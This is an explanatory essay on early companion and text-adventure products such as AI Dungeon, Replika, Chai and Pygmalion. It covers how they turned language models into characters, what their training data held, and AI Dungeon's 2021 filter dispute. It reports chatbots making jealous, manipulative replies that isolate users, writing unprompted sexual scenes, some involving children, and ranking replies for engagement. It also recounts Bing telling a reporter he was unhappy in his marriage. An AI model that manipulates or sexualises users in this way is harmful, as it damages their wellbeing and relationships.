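# Early companion and interactive-fiction products built on lightly filtered language models

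## How the early products turned a text predictor into a companion or storyteller

Companion chatbots and AI text adventures are programs in which a language model plays a character or narrates a story in response to what a user types. Some of the first to become widely used came from small firms and hobbyists: the text game AI Dungeon, the artificial-friend app Replika, the character-chat platform Chai, and Pygmalion, a family of free models for role-play. Between 2019 and 2023, these products gave the public access to lightly filtered models, which had little or no training against harmful replies and few or crude checks on what users saw. Some users received unwanted sexual advances, jealous replies from a chatbot playing their partner, or encouragement to hurt themselves. The fiction in the training data is an obvious possible cause, but there are others, and to tell them apart it helps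 to know how a program that predicts words comes to play a character.

### A chat as a document to be continued

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given the n tokens before it. The program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it has a full reply. The probabilities come from pre-training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the model's prediction errors on a vast body of human writing. *2019*, the AI Dungeon instalment of the history series *50 Years of Text Games*, gives "beef?" and "fish?" as likely continuations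 of "Would you prefer chicken or", because people tend to finish the sentence that way.

A model at this stage is a base model, which continues text and has not yet been trained in how to behave. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compares it to a very sophisticated autocomplete engine. Shanahan and colleagues describe two steps that turn it into a chatbot. A program alternates the user's text with generated text, and a prompt at the top sets the scene like a play script, usually with a few lines of sample dialogue. The program also inserts the speakers' names and hides them from the user. The user sees a conversation, but the model is continuing one growing document, and each reply is text that plausibly comes next.

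Suppose Sam has been chatting for a week with a character named Mira. He began by telling her how much he had missed her, and they have exchanged endearments since. Tonight he types that he is having dinner with an old friend, Anna. The document now contains two lovers and a third person, and human writing has many precedents for what comes next. Mira might tell him to have fun, ask why he never mentioned Anna, or say that if he loved her he would stay in. If Sam had spent the week practising French verbs with her, she would more likely respond with a remark about restaurants. A romantic opening makes a romantic continuation more probable for the same reason that "chicken or" makes "beef" more probable.

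Nothing in a base model fixes Mira's temperament in advance, either. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't settle on one, but generates answers consistent with its earlier answers. If the player asks it to redo the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, an easygoing Mira and a possessive Mira both fit the week's chat. Each line the program draws becomes part of the document that later replies continue, so one reproach drawn by chance makes the next more likely, and Sam can steer Mira into jealousy without meaning to.

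Suspicion, reproach and a demand for proof of love form a relationship script, a familiar sequence of behaviour between partners. Shanahan and colleagues make a similar point with the love triangle, a trope so common that a suitable prompt will lead a model to play the rejected lover. They trace such tropes to the novels, screenplays, biographies and newspaper articles in the training text. They support their argument with reasoning about how the models work and with illustrations, not with an experiment. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) take a similar view of newer systems in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them.

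*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a search for persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. The directions for the four traits studied were present after 0.22 per cent of the pre-training of OLMo-3, a recent model. Later training changed how strongly the traits came out but did not erase the directions. This supports the idea that characters come from pre-training, but the study leaves open which parts of the training text produce them, so it does not show what role fiction plays.

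### Where a developer can change the reply

Training data comes first, and the makers of AI Dungeon, Chai and Pygmalion had little control over it because they started from models that other organisations had already trained. The data determines which versions of Mira the model can produce. If it contained no jealous lovers, real or fictional, Mira's reproach about Anna would be a very unlikely continuation.

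Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen body of text. The objective can stay the same (predict the next word) while the probabilities move toward the new material. Mira's reproach would become more likely after fine-tuning on melodrama and less likely after fine-tuning on helpdesk transcripts. Fine-tuning doesn't take much text. Nick Walton, who made AI Dungeon, fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 30 megabytes of gamebook stories, less than a thousandth of the 40 gigabytes in the model's original training. According to *2019*, the writers of those stories later noticed some of their characters' names turning up suspiciously often in the game.

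Safety tuning is training that makes a model refuse, soften or redirect harmful replies. A safety-tuned model would tend to have Mira wish Sam a good evening even after a week of endearments.

A persona prompt is a short description of a character, placed before the chat so that the model continues in that role. If it describes Mira as "devoted, a little insecure," replies that fit that description become more likely before Sam types anything. Pygmalion's format gave the character's name and a few sentences about her, then the dialogue so far, then her name and a colon for the model to continue from. *PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023) describes a fuller version on Character.AI, a commercial role-play site whose users donated their chat logs to the Pygmalion project. Each character's creator wrote the greeting that opened every conversation and could add sample dialogues. AI Dungeon used an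 opening scene for the same purpose, and later let players pin facts, such as Anna being Sam's former girlfriend, which the program sent again with every request.

A developer can also have the program generate several candidate replies and show only one. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai did this with a reward model, a second model that scored each candidate by how likely the user was to keep chatting. Showing the top scorer is called best-of-N selection. If one reply in ten contains the reproach, the chance that at least one of four candidates contains it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. If the reward model always ranked the reproach first, Sam would see it about a third of the time, with no change to the underlying language model. Whether reproaches do score well would have to be tested. Users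 could also select replies themselves, because AI Dungeon and Chai both had a button for regenerating a reply, and Sam could keep pressing it until Mira responded the way he wanted.

The filter comes last. It is a separate check that blocks or replaces a user's input or a model's output. A list of forbidden words would not catch the reproach about Anna, because no single word in it is obscene or violent. Relationship scripts are generally hard to filter because the problem lies in the sequence of messages, and a filter that checks one message at a time cannot detect it.

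### Four products, 2019 to 2023

Walton was a student at Brigham Young University when he released the first AI Dungeon in spring 2019. The December version, built on the largest GPT-2, let players type any action and continued the story from there. It had 100,000 players within a week and over a million by February 2020. His company, Latitude, added OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 in mid-2020.

Eugenia Kuyda's company Luka released Replika in November 2017, after Kuyda had turned a dead friend's text messages into a chatbot. Replika gives each user one lasting companion, a friend in the free version and a partner or spouse in the paid one. It had ten million users by January 2023.

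Chai is an app on which people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine and colleagues report that it has millions of daily users. The company, Chai Research, built its chatbot on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI released openly in June 2021.

Pygmalion came from PygmalionAI, a community of role-play enthusiasts who began collecting chat logs in December 2022 because good dialogue data was scarce. They released models rather than a service, so whoever ran a model chose what filter to use, if any.

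| Product | Dates | Language model | Further training data | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon | First version spring 2019; second version December 2019 | GPT-2, then GPT-3 from mid-2020 | About 30 MB of gamebook stories (GPT-2 version) | Few constraints at first; new content filter in April 2021 |
| Replika | Released November 2017 | GPT-3 for a time, later the company's own model | Each user's answers to a series of questions | Erotic role-play (sexual scenes acted out in text) removed February 2023, restored that spring for earlier users |
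| Chai | Millions of daily users by March 2023 | GPT-J | Novels and other literature | None in the pipeline published in March 2023 |
| Pygmalion | Data collection from December 2022; a model in use by March 2023 | GPT-J, later also Meta's LLaMA | 56 MB of real and partly machine-generated dialogue (GPT-J version) | Written warning |

*Pygmalion 6B*, the model's public description, contains the warning in the last row that the model is unsuitable for minors and will produce X-rated content under certain circumstances.

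Safety tuning was not yet standard in commercial models when Replika and AI Dungeon launched, judging mainly by the dates. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, came out more than two years after the second AI Dungeon. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on replies written by human labellers, then trained it further on the labellers' rankings of its outputs, and toxic output fell. In May 2023, Shanahan and colleagues described such methods as widely used in commercial chatbots. The absence of safety tuning in 2019 is therefore weak evidence about Walton's judgement. Chai is harder to excuse in 2023, because the method was public by then and EleutherAI had warned that GPT-J was not a product in itself and was unfit for deployment without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation. Fine-tuning on novels technically complied with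 that warning but hardly addressed the concern behind it.

### Rival explanations of a harmful reply

Suppose Sam does get the reproach, cancels dinner, and sees less of his friends from then on. Why did that line appear? *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) discusses a wide range of possible causes of what it calls high attachment anxiety in a companion, meaning neediness, manipulation when the user spends time with others, and hostility when the user is away. The paper is conceptual and presents the causal links as untested hypotheses. Five explanations matter for the early products.

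Knox and colleagues suggest that companions may pick up jealousy from dramatic portrayals of relationships in their training data, but they also mention real expressions of jealousy in online forums. Since those forum posts would remain even if every novel were removed, anyone who blames fiction specifically has to show that it adds something that ordinary writing about love and resentment does not, such as more jealousy, or jealousy that escalates the way a plot does.

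Another explanation is that the model follows the user's lead, as when Sam supplied the endearments. Some users go much further. Knox and colleagues found a Character.AI character called "possessive boyfriend", and a person who opens a chat with it has more or less asked for jealousy. The user's lead can't explain everything, since reviewers of AI Dungeon complained of graphic and sexual passages that players had done nothing to prompt.

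Selection for engagement can favour jealous lines even if nobody intended the jealousy. When Mira reproaches Sam, he defends himself, her next line continues the quarrel, and the session gets longer. A reward model built to predict continued chatting would therefore favour the reproach. But ranking can only promote lines that the language model already produces, so one of the other explanations must account for why it produces them.

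When the design is deliberate, someone at the company wanted the companion to behave this way, or at least to seem to have feelings a user could hurt. Knox and colleagues call the second, milder motive designing for believability. The intent behind Replika is hard to establish. Kuyda said the app was never meant for erotic talk, while users pointed to its sexually suggestive advertisements.

Missing safeguards explain why the line reached Sam, but not where it came from. The safeguards of the period also didn't work reliably. Microsoft had good reason to want a polite assistant, but in February 2023 its Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4, repeatedly told the reporter Kevin Roose that he was unhappy in his marriage because he was not with the chatbot.

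Most of these explanations can be true at once. A script can come from the training data, a user's endearments can make it likely, and a reward model can then make it common. Measuring how much each contributes would require changing one while holding the others fixed, which commercial products seldom allow.

Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the problem. Training records can show that jealous lovers or sexual scenes were in the text, but not that they caused a given reply. Platform records, such as stored conversations, can show whether the user or the program introduced a theme first. Live product tests, if the company assigns users at random, can show how a new model or ranking method affects the outcomes the company chose to measure. User reports can show that a behaviour occurred and how people took it, but are a poor guide to how often it occurred. Case reports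 can follow one person's conversations up to a death or a crime, but can't show what would have happened if that person had never used the app. Laboratory experiments can vary the stories in the training data while keeping the prompt fixed. This makes them the most direct test of the fiction explanation, though the models they use may differ considerably from those Replika or Chai offered to users.

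## What the training records say about stories, erotica and chat logs

The small companies and hobbyists behind these products mostly started from a model that someone else had trained, so the training records begin with OpenAI and EleutherAI. Some of these records are detailed. EleutherAI published a breakdown of the text used to train GPT-J, and an AI Dungeon player recovered the file of stories that Walton used. Other records are only a sentence or two on a model card, the public description that a developer posts with a model.

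### Books and web pages in the base models

OpenAI assembled GPT-2's training text from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had upvoted. This selection rule does not indicate how much of the text was fiction.

For GPT-3, OpenAI used books as well as web pages. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, remark that GPT-3's developers discussed the ethics of the model but not of the text they trained it on. They also worked out an indirect check on which kinds of text resembled GPT-3's training data. Applied to books, it is:

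Δ = (GPT-3's error on books − GPT-3's error on web pages) − (reference model's error on books − reference model's error on web pages)

The errors are in bits per byte, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The team trained the reference model, which is much smaller, on a mixture including both books and web pages. Comparing GPT-3 with it allows for the possibility that books are harder to predict. If Δ is near zero, GPT-3 does about as well on books, relative to web pages, as a model that had such books in its training data.

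The published figures for the largest GPT-3 model give a Δ of about 0.001 (0.081 − 0.080) for Books3, a large collection of e-books, and about 0.35 for a collection of mathematics, physics and computer science papers. Gao and colleagues call the measure only a proxy, and it can't identify individual titles, but the Books3 result is consistent with GPT-3 having been trained on many similar books.

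GPT-J is much better documented. EleutherAI trained it on the Pile, 825 gibibytes of mostly English text from 22 sources, with extra weight on the sources it considered best. Four of the sources contain a lot of fiction.

| Source | Contents | Share of the weighted text | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | Fiction and non-fiction e-books from a private file-sharing site | 12.07% | 1.5 |
| Project Gutenberg | Western classics from before 1919 | 2.17% | 2.5 |
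| OpenSubtitles | Film and television subtitles | 1.55% | 1.5 |
| BookCorpus2 | 17,868 books by unpublished authors | 0.75% | 1.5 |

The three book collections make up 15 per cent of the Pile. Novels must account for less than that, because Books3 mixes them with non-fiction in unknown proportions. General web pages make up another 28 per cent, and these may include stories people posted online. GPT-J was trained on 402 billion tokens, about one pass through the weighted text, and on the paper's figures roughly 50 billion of those came from the book collections. Gao and colleagues included books partly because books help a model tell a coherent story.

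The team behind the Pile considered including fan fiction, of which there were hundreds of gibibytes online, but dropped it because other text was easier to get. They also scraped and processed Literotica, a site where people post short erotic stories, but left it out, partly because the stories contained a lot of stereotyping, including racial fetishes, and needed more vetting than the team had given any other data. Without fan fiction, Literotica would also have been the only short fiction in the Pile, and the team expected this to bias the model. They don't specify the bias, but presumably a model trained only on erotic short stories will tend to make any short story erotic, and developers who later fine-tuned on a narrow set of stories ran a similar risk.

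The Pile leaves out Literotica but still contains profanity and lewd language, as EleutherAI warns in its model card, *GPT-J 6B*. Gao and colleagues chose to document such material rather than remove all of it, because what counts as unsuitable depends on what someone is building. Using a program that flags profane words, they found that most parts of the Pile were less profane than its general web pages. Like a list of forbidden words, though, the program would miss abusive behavior described without profanity, such as a husband controlling his wife.

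EleutherAI also recommended that a human curate or filter GPT-J's outputs before release, both to censor undesirable content and to improve quality. Human review is reasonable for a single piece of writing, such as a poem, but not for every reply in a live chat app. A chat developer who took the advice seriously would therefore have needed an automatic filter, safety tuning or both.

So GPT-J could very probably write a love scene or a jealous quarrel before any hobbyist touched it, and the same goes for GPT-3.

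### Branching stories in AI Dungeon

Walton needed text in which a player acts and the world responds. He explained in a university blog post, which mxdwn Games quotes, that he got it from chooseyourstory.com, where amateur writers post stories that let the reader choose what happens next. He picked stories written in the second person.

Walton had to turn each branching story into a sequence of words. According to the instructions in AIDungeon, the game's public code repository, he first stored each story as a tree, with an opening passage, the actions open to the reader, the result of each action, and under each result the next set of actions. He then converted the trees into one very long text file. Each story in the file begins with a marker, followed by a second-person passage that sets the scene. An action then appears on its own line after a ">" sign, followed by its result, and actions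 and results alternate until a closing marker. In Walton's sample, a survivor looks for food and doesn't find any.

The game used the same layout. When a player typed an action, GPT-2 continued with the kind of passage that had followed similar lines in the stories.

Because the narrator in this format tells the player what "you" do, the model wrote actions for the player's own character. Someone could type a harmless action, get back a violent or sexual passage, and end up with a saved story in which "you" did those things. The conversion may also have given some material extra weight. If the file contains every route through a story from start to finish, the opening and its characters appear once for each route.

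At the launch, Walton estimated that the file held around eight million tokens, and the version he released had been trained on it about twice. He trained on 32 examples at a time because smaller batches made the model memorise particular stories or skewed its output towards the ones it had processed last. This is a common problem with small datasets, and it would show up in the game.

Latitude fine-tuned GPT-3 in the same way, on text adventures. Walton (2020) disclosed this on Twitter while warning people not to judge GPT-3 by what they saw in AI Dungeon. The company also gave the model only the last 1,000 or so tokens of a story and blocked certain tokens, partly for safety. GPT-2 generated the first passage after a player's custom opening.

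Walton didn't specify which text adventures. The best evidence is *AuroraPurgatio*, an analysis that a pseudonymous player called Aurora published in May 2021. Walton had confirmed on 7 December 2019 that a file in the public repository was the training data, and he deleted it the next day. The repository's history still held a copy, which Aurora recovered and searched for keywords. The text in the file came from 93 stories, and Aurora found that it included torture, sexual assault, racism and sexual material involving minors.

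Aurora was furious with Latitude and picked passages to make a case against it. These keyword searches can prove that something is in a file, but they don't reliably show how typical it is. The analysis covers the worst stories in detail but gives almost no information about the others.

The stories' own writers had noticed recurring names, many of them invented, such as Count Grey, Doctor Kovas and a race called the svelk. Aurora typed these names into the GPT-2 and GPT-3 versions of the game, and the program gave the characters much the same roles as in the file. Aurora also reports that the names appeared so often in ordinary play that they had become a running joke. The wiki TV Tropes likewise describes the game inserting them into unrelated adventures, and says that Latitude acknowledged the joke.

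Invented names help trace a story's source. Hardly anything on the internet outside chooseyourstory.com is about the svelk, so when one appears in a player's detective story, it almost certainly came from that site. It is less certain that it came through the fine-tuning. GPT-3's original training included a great many web pages, perhaps with some of the site's stories among them, in which case typing in a name would bring the character back even without fine-tuning. Characters that appear without the player naming them are better evidence of fine-tuning, because it is hard to see why a few amateur stories would have so much influence on a model trained on a big slice of the web. Aurora gives no count of these appearances, though.

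It's a pity that there is no such dye for ordinary behaviour such as jealousy.

In *OpenAI and Filters*, a 2023 help page for AI Dungeon, Latitude admits that community members had found unsafe data in its fine-tuning text and that it should have screened the text better. It removed the material and trained a new model. The company then concluded that OpenAI's base model also contained unsafe data, and the game kept producing unsafe passages, which got some players banned for text they hadn't written.

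Latitude's removal of the offending stories is about as close as the training records come to an experiment. The behaviour continued, which suggests that the fine-tuning stories were not the only cause. But AI Dungeon's account gives no rates from before and after, so the clean-up may have helped a lot or hardly at all. It also doesn't define "unsafe" or explain how Latitude discovered what was in OpenAI's model. I think the claim about the base model is very likely true, given how much web text went into GPT-3, but Latitude had a motive to share the blame because it had fallen out with OpenAI over content rules.

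In 2019, Walton wanted the format of the training stories, and their tone came with it. Latitude now chooses the tone deliberately when it fine-tunes models, and advertises it. AI Dungeon's current guide to its models describes Wayfarer Small 2, an in-house fine-tune for players who want a pessimistic world full of injury and unfriendly people.

### Light novels and erotica in lit-6B

Walton used 30 megabytes of stories. A developer known as hakurei used about 70 times as much to build lit-6B, a version of GPT-J for writing fiction. According to *Lit-6B*, the training text was 2 gigabytes of light novels (a Japanese form of short popular novel), erotica and annotated literature. EleutherAI had scraped erotic fiction and then decided against using it, but hakurei added erotic fiction at the next step. It is unknown whether any of it came from Literotica.

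In the annotated part, hakurei placed a line of tags in square brackets before each text, giving details such as title, author, genre and style. The published example is H. P. Lovecraft's story *The Dunwich Horror*, which has the genre "Horror", the style "Dark" and tags for third-person narration and scariness. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to follow a line like that with dark, frightening prose, so a writer can get such prose by typing a similar line without any story text. Writers can also combine tags to ask for a mixture that no single book in the data had.

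Like a persona prompt, the tags leave the model's parameters alone and select among the kinds of writing it can already produce.

Even without a tag, Sam's week of endearments to Mira would influence the model's output much as a romance tag would. Likely continuations would then include the things lovers do in light novels and erotica, which may well involve more drama than Sam wanted.

Hakurei offered lit-6B for entertainment and as an assistant for fiction writers. A possessive lover can be a good character in a story, and a writer who dislikes one can delete the paragraph. Chai later built a companion chatbot on the same model, so real people received messages written in the same style.

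Hakurei doesn't say how much of the 2 gigabytes was erotica, but even a tenth would be 200 megabytes, several times the size of Pygmalion's whole dialogue set. PromptLayer's *GPT-J-6B-Shinen* describes another GPT-J fine-tune besides Lit-6B. The developer KoboldAI made it specifically for adult fiction, with its own system of theme tags.

### Pygmalion and the donated chats

Pygmalion's makers trained it mainly on dialogue rather than novels. According to *Pygmalion 6B*, they began with ConvoGPT, a model hakurei had also published, and trained it further on their 56 megabytes of conversations.

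The records don't show that Pygmalion inherited lit-6B's erotica. Both trace back to hakurei, but ConvoGPT is a separate model from lit-6B, and the Pygmalion card doesn't describe ConvoGPT's training text, which may or may not have included fiction.

The card lists about 48.5 million tokens of fine-tuning. English text usually has about four characters per token, so the 56-megabyte dataset should hold only about 14 million. Either the model went through the data roughly three times, or each training example repeated the character description and the earlier part of the chat. Both would strengthen the effect of a small dataset. The dataset was still tiny compared with the roughly 50 billion tokens of books in GPT-J's original training.

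Training on the dialogue taught the model to stay in character reliably. A plain base model given a description of Mira may respond with more description, or write Sam's next message for him. Pygmalion's training examples all used its persona format, so the model learned to answer as the character described. This is useful for role-play, but it makes a troubling reply hard to trace, because if a user's description calls Mira jealous, the model has been trained to give jealous replies.

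PygmalionAI seems to have done little testing before releasing the model. Besides the warning about X-rated output, *Pygmalion 6B* has a section for known issues, which says the developers hadn't played with the model enough to list any. The card for the next version, in Neko-Institute-of-Science's converted copy, *pygmalion-7b*, warns that the model may produce undesirable text even when the prompt contains nothing offensive, so the developers did not think users' prompts explained all such output.

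In their paper on the chat logs, Gosling and Dale attribute the project to a shortage of good dialogue data and a wish to make conversational models accessible to everyone. They don't mention Character.AI's content filter as a motive, though many contributors may have been role-players who were fed up with the filter and wanted a model without one.

Those chat logs became PIPPA, a public dataset of just over a million messages from 25,940 conversations with 1,254 characters. Volunteers ran a browser script that copied their Character.AI chats and the character descriptions, then sent them to PygmalionAI. Volunteers could keep their chats out of the public release, so the developers may have had more logs for training than were published. Gosling and Dale collected the logs mainly to train the Pygmalion models, but PIPPA is not the same as the 56 megabytes of data, drawn from multiple sources,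 used to fine-tune Pygmalion 6B.

Creators labelled their characters by category, most often as anime, fantasy or action. Gosling and Dale put this down to the tastes of their community. They removed what personal information they could find but did not check all the logs, and they warn that some of the material may be inappropriate.

A few very long chats dominate the dataset. The median conversation has 10 turns and the mean is about 40, so the shorter half of the conversations holds at most about 12 per cent of the turns. The longest conversation has 11,491 turns, more than 1 per cent of the dataset. Unless the developers cut the long chats down, a model trained on these logs would therefore learn mostly from the most devoted users. If those users tended to have intense romantic chats or long sword fights, the model would learn more from such chats than their share of conversations would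 suggest.

Character.AI's model wrote roughly half of PIPPA, so when PygmalionAI trained on these logs, it taught its own model to predict what Character.AI's had written. If Character.AI's model tended to sulk whenever a user mentioned a friend, the logs would contain those sulky replies. Training on them would make Pygmalion more likely to sulk in the same situation, even if no novelist had written such lines.

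Gosling and Dale noticed that the bots' messages were usually longer than the users', and they suggest that Character.AI may have trained its model on high-quality role-play writing, which tends to be wordier than casual chat. If they are right, role-play fiction influenced Pygmalion indirectly, through Character.AI's replies.

Users shaped the logs as well, because Character.AI also let them regenerate replies. A jealous line may have stayed in a log because the user enjoyed it. When that line was used to train Pygmalion, it could reflect Character.AI's own data, the character's description, the user's messages and the user's choice among replies. The log includes the description and the messages, but it doesn't show why Character.AI's model produced the line.

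PIPPA is still in use. PygmalionAI built Pygmalion-3 by fine-tuning a newer base model, Mistral's Nemo, on hundreds of millions of tokens that included PIPPA, role-play forums, creative writing and instructions. The developers state that they did not fine-tune it to be "safe and harmless", because they intend it only for fictional writing as entertainment. They had used the same wording for the 7B model, so this looks like a settled policy rather than a hobby project's early oversight.

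### How the models are related

The lines of descent look like this, with the text that each developer added in brackets:

- GPT-2 (web pages)
  - AI Dungeon's GPT-2 version (gamebook stories)
- GPT-3 (web pages and books)
  - AI Dungeon's GPT-3 versions (text adventures, apparently the same stories)
- GPT-J (the Pile)
  - lit-6B (light novels, erotica and annotated literature)
    - Chai's companion chatbot
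  - GPT-J-6B-Shinen (adult fiction)
  - ConvoGPT (text unknown)
    - Pygmalion 6B (real and partly machine-generated dialogue)
- LLaMA
  - Pygmalion 7B (part of the dialogue data from a version of Pygmalion 6B)
- Mistral Nemo
  - Pygmalion-3 (PIPPA, role-play forums, creative writing and instructions)

Character.AI's model belongs on a separate branch, since PygmalionAI never had its parameters. It passed on only the text of its replies.

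Chai's chatbot and Pygmalion 6B both descend from GPT-J. If both produced jealous partners, the jealousy could come from the Pile, GPT-J's training data, rather than from fine-tuning on fiction. Comparing Pygmalion 6B with Pygmalion 7B would be more informative, because they share dialogue data but have different base models. A quirk that appeared in both, but in neither base model, would point to the dialogue data. A fair comparison would require giving all the models the same prompts and sampling many replies from each.

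### Genre is on record, jealousy is not

None of these records includes a count of how often one partner in a couple is jealous or controlling. Gao and colleagues sorted the Pile by source and topic, and measured profanity and bias. Aurora searched for violence, sexual assault and bigotry. PIPPA's labels describe genres, and hakurei's tags describe genre and style. These searches, measurements and labels are relevant to sexual content, because a developer who trains a model on erotica should expect it to write some. They are much less useful for relationship scripts, which can appear in a fantasy adventure, a realistic novel or a stranger's account of a divorce.

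The nearest thing to a study of relationships is a test of gender bias in the Pile. Gao and colleagues looked for adjectives and adverbs that appear more often in sentences with "she" than in sentences with "he", giving more weight to common words. "Little", "married", "sexual" and "happy" were among the words most skewed towards women, while "military" and "criminal" skewed towards men. These results suggest something about how the text portrays women, but the test can't distinguish descriptions of happy marriages from descriptions of marriages in which the husband reads his wife's messages.

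To test the fiction explanation on the training text, researchers would need to define the script precisely. They could then have people mark it in samples of novels, erotica, forum posts and chat logs, and check whether it occurs more often per million words in fiction.

PIPPA would be a good place to start because it is public and includes the character descriptions with the conversations. A researcher could exclude characters whose descriptions include jealousy, then check whether the user or the bot brought it up first in the remaining chats.

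## AI Dungeon in 2021: what platform records and a failed filter revealed

Within days of AI Dungeon's release in December 2019, players were arguing about whether they or the program brought sex into the stories. Some enjoyed how fluently the game wrote sexual scenes, while others complained that it raised the subject unasked. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) includes the example of a player who tried to mount a dragon to travel and got a sexual scene instead. In human writing, the word "mount" comes before both riding scenes and sexual ones.

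In the first months, players reported that the game sometimes put children into sexual scenes. Walton acknowledged the problem on the game's Reddit forum, where he wrote that several players had sent him examples that made them deeply uncomfortable. He said the company was working on a filter.

Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* dates AI Dungeon's content problems to the arrival of GPT-3, but WIRED's chronology puts the first complaints about half a year earlier, when the game still ran on GPT-2. GPT-3 therefore can't have started the problems, though it may have made them worse.

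### Safe mode, and an exemption from OpenAI's filters

Latitude's first remedy was safe mode, an optional setting that removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain words. By 2021 it was on by default. A journalist at the business magazine Utah Business turned it off and began a story about a princess rescuing her kingdom, which turned graphic on the first play. The journalist thought most of the game's pornographic text came from the AI, though players might prompt it. The journalist based this impression on playing the game and reading the forums, rather than on a count.

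Safe mode's word list removed only blunt phrasings. Some players told WIRED that safe mode improved the erotic writing, because the program resorted to analogy and euphemism. In 2020, players also noticed a filter that replaced the word "rape" with "respect". Latitude soon dropped that filter.

In July 2020 Latitude moved its paying players to GPT-3. OpenAI required most of its customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it exempted Latitude. OpenAI must have known what the game was like, since it used the game in its own marketing and, according to Latitude's announcement of the new version, called Dragon, the two companies had collaborated for several weeks. There was a reason for the exemption, because a filter that blocked sex and fantasy violence would have made an adventure game nearly unplayable. The exemption also gave the public fairly direct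 access to a base model fine-tuned for the game.

Walton told Utah Business in February 2021 that Latitude was trying to constrain the model and wanted to help people avoid material they didn't want, but did not intend to police what players did in their stories. He said that programmers of ordinary games start with nothing and build each possibility, while with a language model everything is possible at the start and developers have to work out what to take away.

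### The test of 26 April

OpenAI and Latitude give different accounts of who found the sexual stories about children and contacted the other. OpenAI told WIRED that in April a new monitoring system had revealed that some players were typing words that led the game to write such stories, and that it asked Latitude to act at once. Latitude says on the AI Dungeon help site that it noticed the stories itself, among those that players had published in early 2021, and approached OpenAI. Both could be true, because OpenAI's system presumably covered private play as well. OpenAI didn't say how many players were involved or how its system determined that a player had prompted a story.

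OpenAI then prohibited such content. Latitude agreed with the prohibition but later objected to the timetable. By its account, it could either adopt OpenAI's own filters, which it thought far too strict for the game, or write its own in a very short time. It wrote its own, believing that OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down.

Latitude switched the filter on as a test on 26 April 2021 without announcing it. Players began getting a message that the AI didn't know what to say, and they guessed at the reason. The next day, Latitude explained that the test was meant to stop sexual content involving minors, including in fantasy settings, and that it would still allow consensual sex between adults, violence and profanity.

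The filter also caught a lot of other text. The most famous example was an "8-year-old laptop". TechSpot reports that another player got a warning for describing a stupid British boy in a green jacket. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes two more cases. In one, the filter flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the player used a swear word. In the other, it kept a mother from hugging her children goodbye before work.

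Latitude didn't publish the filter's rules. Techdirt describes it as a blocklist, and the errors fit that description. A program that matches phrases can flag "8-year-old" but can't use the next word, which shows that the age belongs to a computer. "Boy" and "children" appear in many innocent stories as well as forbidden ones. Players also posted screenshots of passages that the filter plainly should have stopped but didn't. A blocklist can miss such passages because a writer can make a character's age clear without giving a number.

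Even a much better filter would have produced many wrong flags, because players created so many adventures. They created 343,000 in four days that April, or about 86,000 a day, according to Symmetrical Data Security's *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021), a copy of a security researcher's report. Suppose, for illustration, that one adventure in a thousand broke the rule, and that the filter caught nine in ten of those while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the rest. Each day Latitude, which had 20 employees, would get about 77 correct flags and 1,700 wrong ones, or about 22 mistakes for every correct flag.

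This may also explain why reviewers disagreed. Screen Rant, in an article updated that June, judged that the system mostly worked and that wrong flags seemed to be the exception, while players on Reddit saw little except wrong flags. In the illustration, the filter correctly passes 98 per cent of innocent adventures, yet nearly all of its flags are wrong.

### Bans for text the program wrote

The first version of the filter banned people automatically, and it could ban someone who had typed nothing objectionable. Each request to the model included the recent story as well as the player's latest action, so a check on incoming text would also examine passages the model had written. Unless the program tracked who wrote each line, it would attribute all of the text to the player.

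An anonymous commenter below the Techdirt case study says that players lost their accounts after sending a passage the AI had written back to it to get the next one. One comment is weak evidence of how the bans came about, but there is better evidence that they happened, since Latitude itself admits that such bans occurred.

Players could edit or undo a passage before continuing, so a careful player might have avoided sending it back to the model. But a player who skimmed a long passage, or who disliked it and typed an action to change the subject, still sent it back. Screen Rant repeats players' reports that innocent scenes with a child in them had turned sexual without prompting. If those reports are right, the first version of the filter could penalize the players who had the most reason to complain about the model.

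### The quarrel over reading private stories

Latitude's staff also read flagged stories, including ones players had never shared. The company said it did this to improve the filter, enforce its policies and comply with the law. On the chat service Discord, it explained that a reviewer would stop reading if a flag looked mistaken, but might go through the same person's other stories if it looked correct. Walton told Vice that people looked at stories only in the very few cases that violated the terms of service. That can't have been quite right, since a reviewer had to open a story to find out whether the flag was a mistake.

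The players reporters interviewed generally accepted that Latitude had to moderate. One, who went by Mimi and claimed to have written more than a million words with the game, understood why Latitude would police stories that other people could read but thought private fiction was different. Many players agreed. They had written their private stories on the understanding that nobody would look, Latitude had allowed adult themes, and the company changed the terms without warning.

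Some users risked more than embarrassment. A married man told Vice that he used the game to explore fantasies his wife didn't share, because he could do so without being unfaithful. A Reddit user called CabbieCat used it to deal with having been sexually assaulted as a child, and valued being able to pause or edit a scene. A filter that searched for children and sex together would be especially likely to flag these stories, and a stranger at Latitude would then read this private writing. CabbieCat compared the new policy to discovering a hidden camera in the bedroom.

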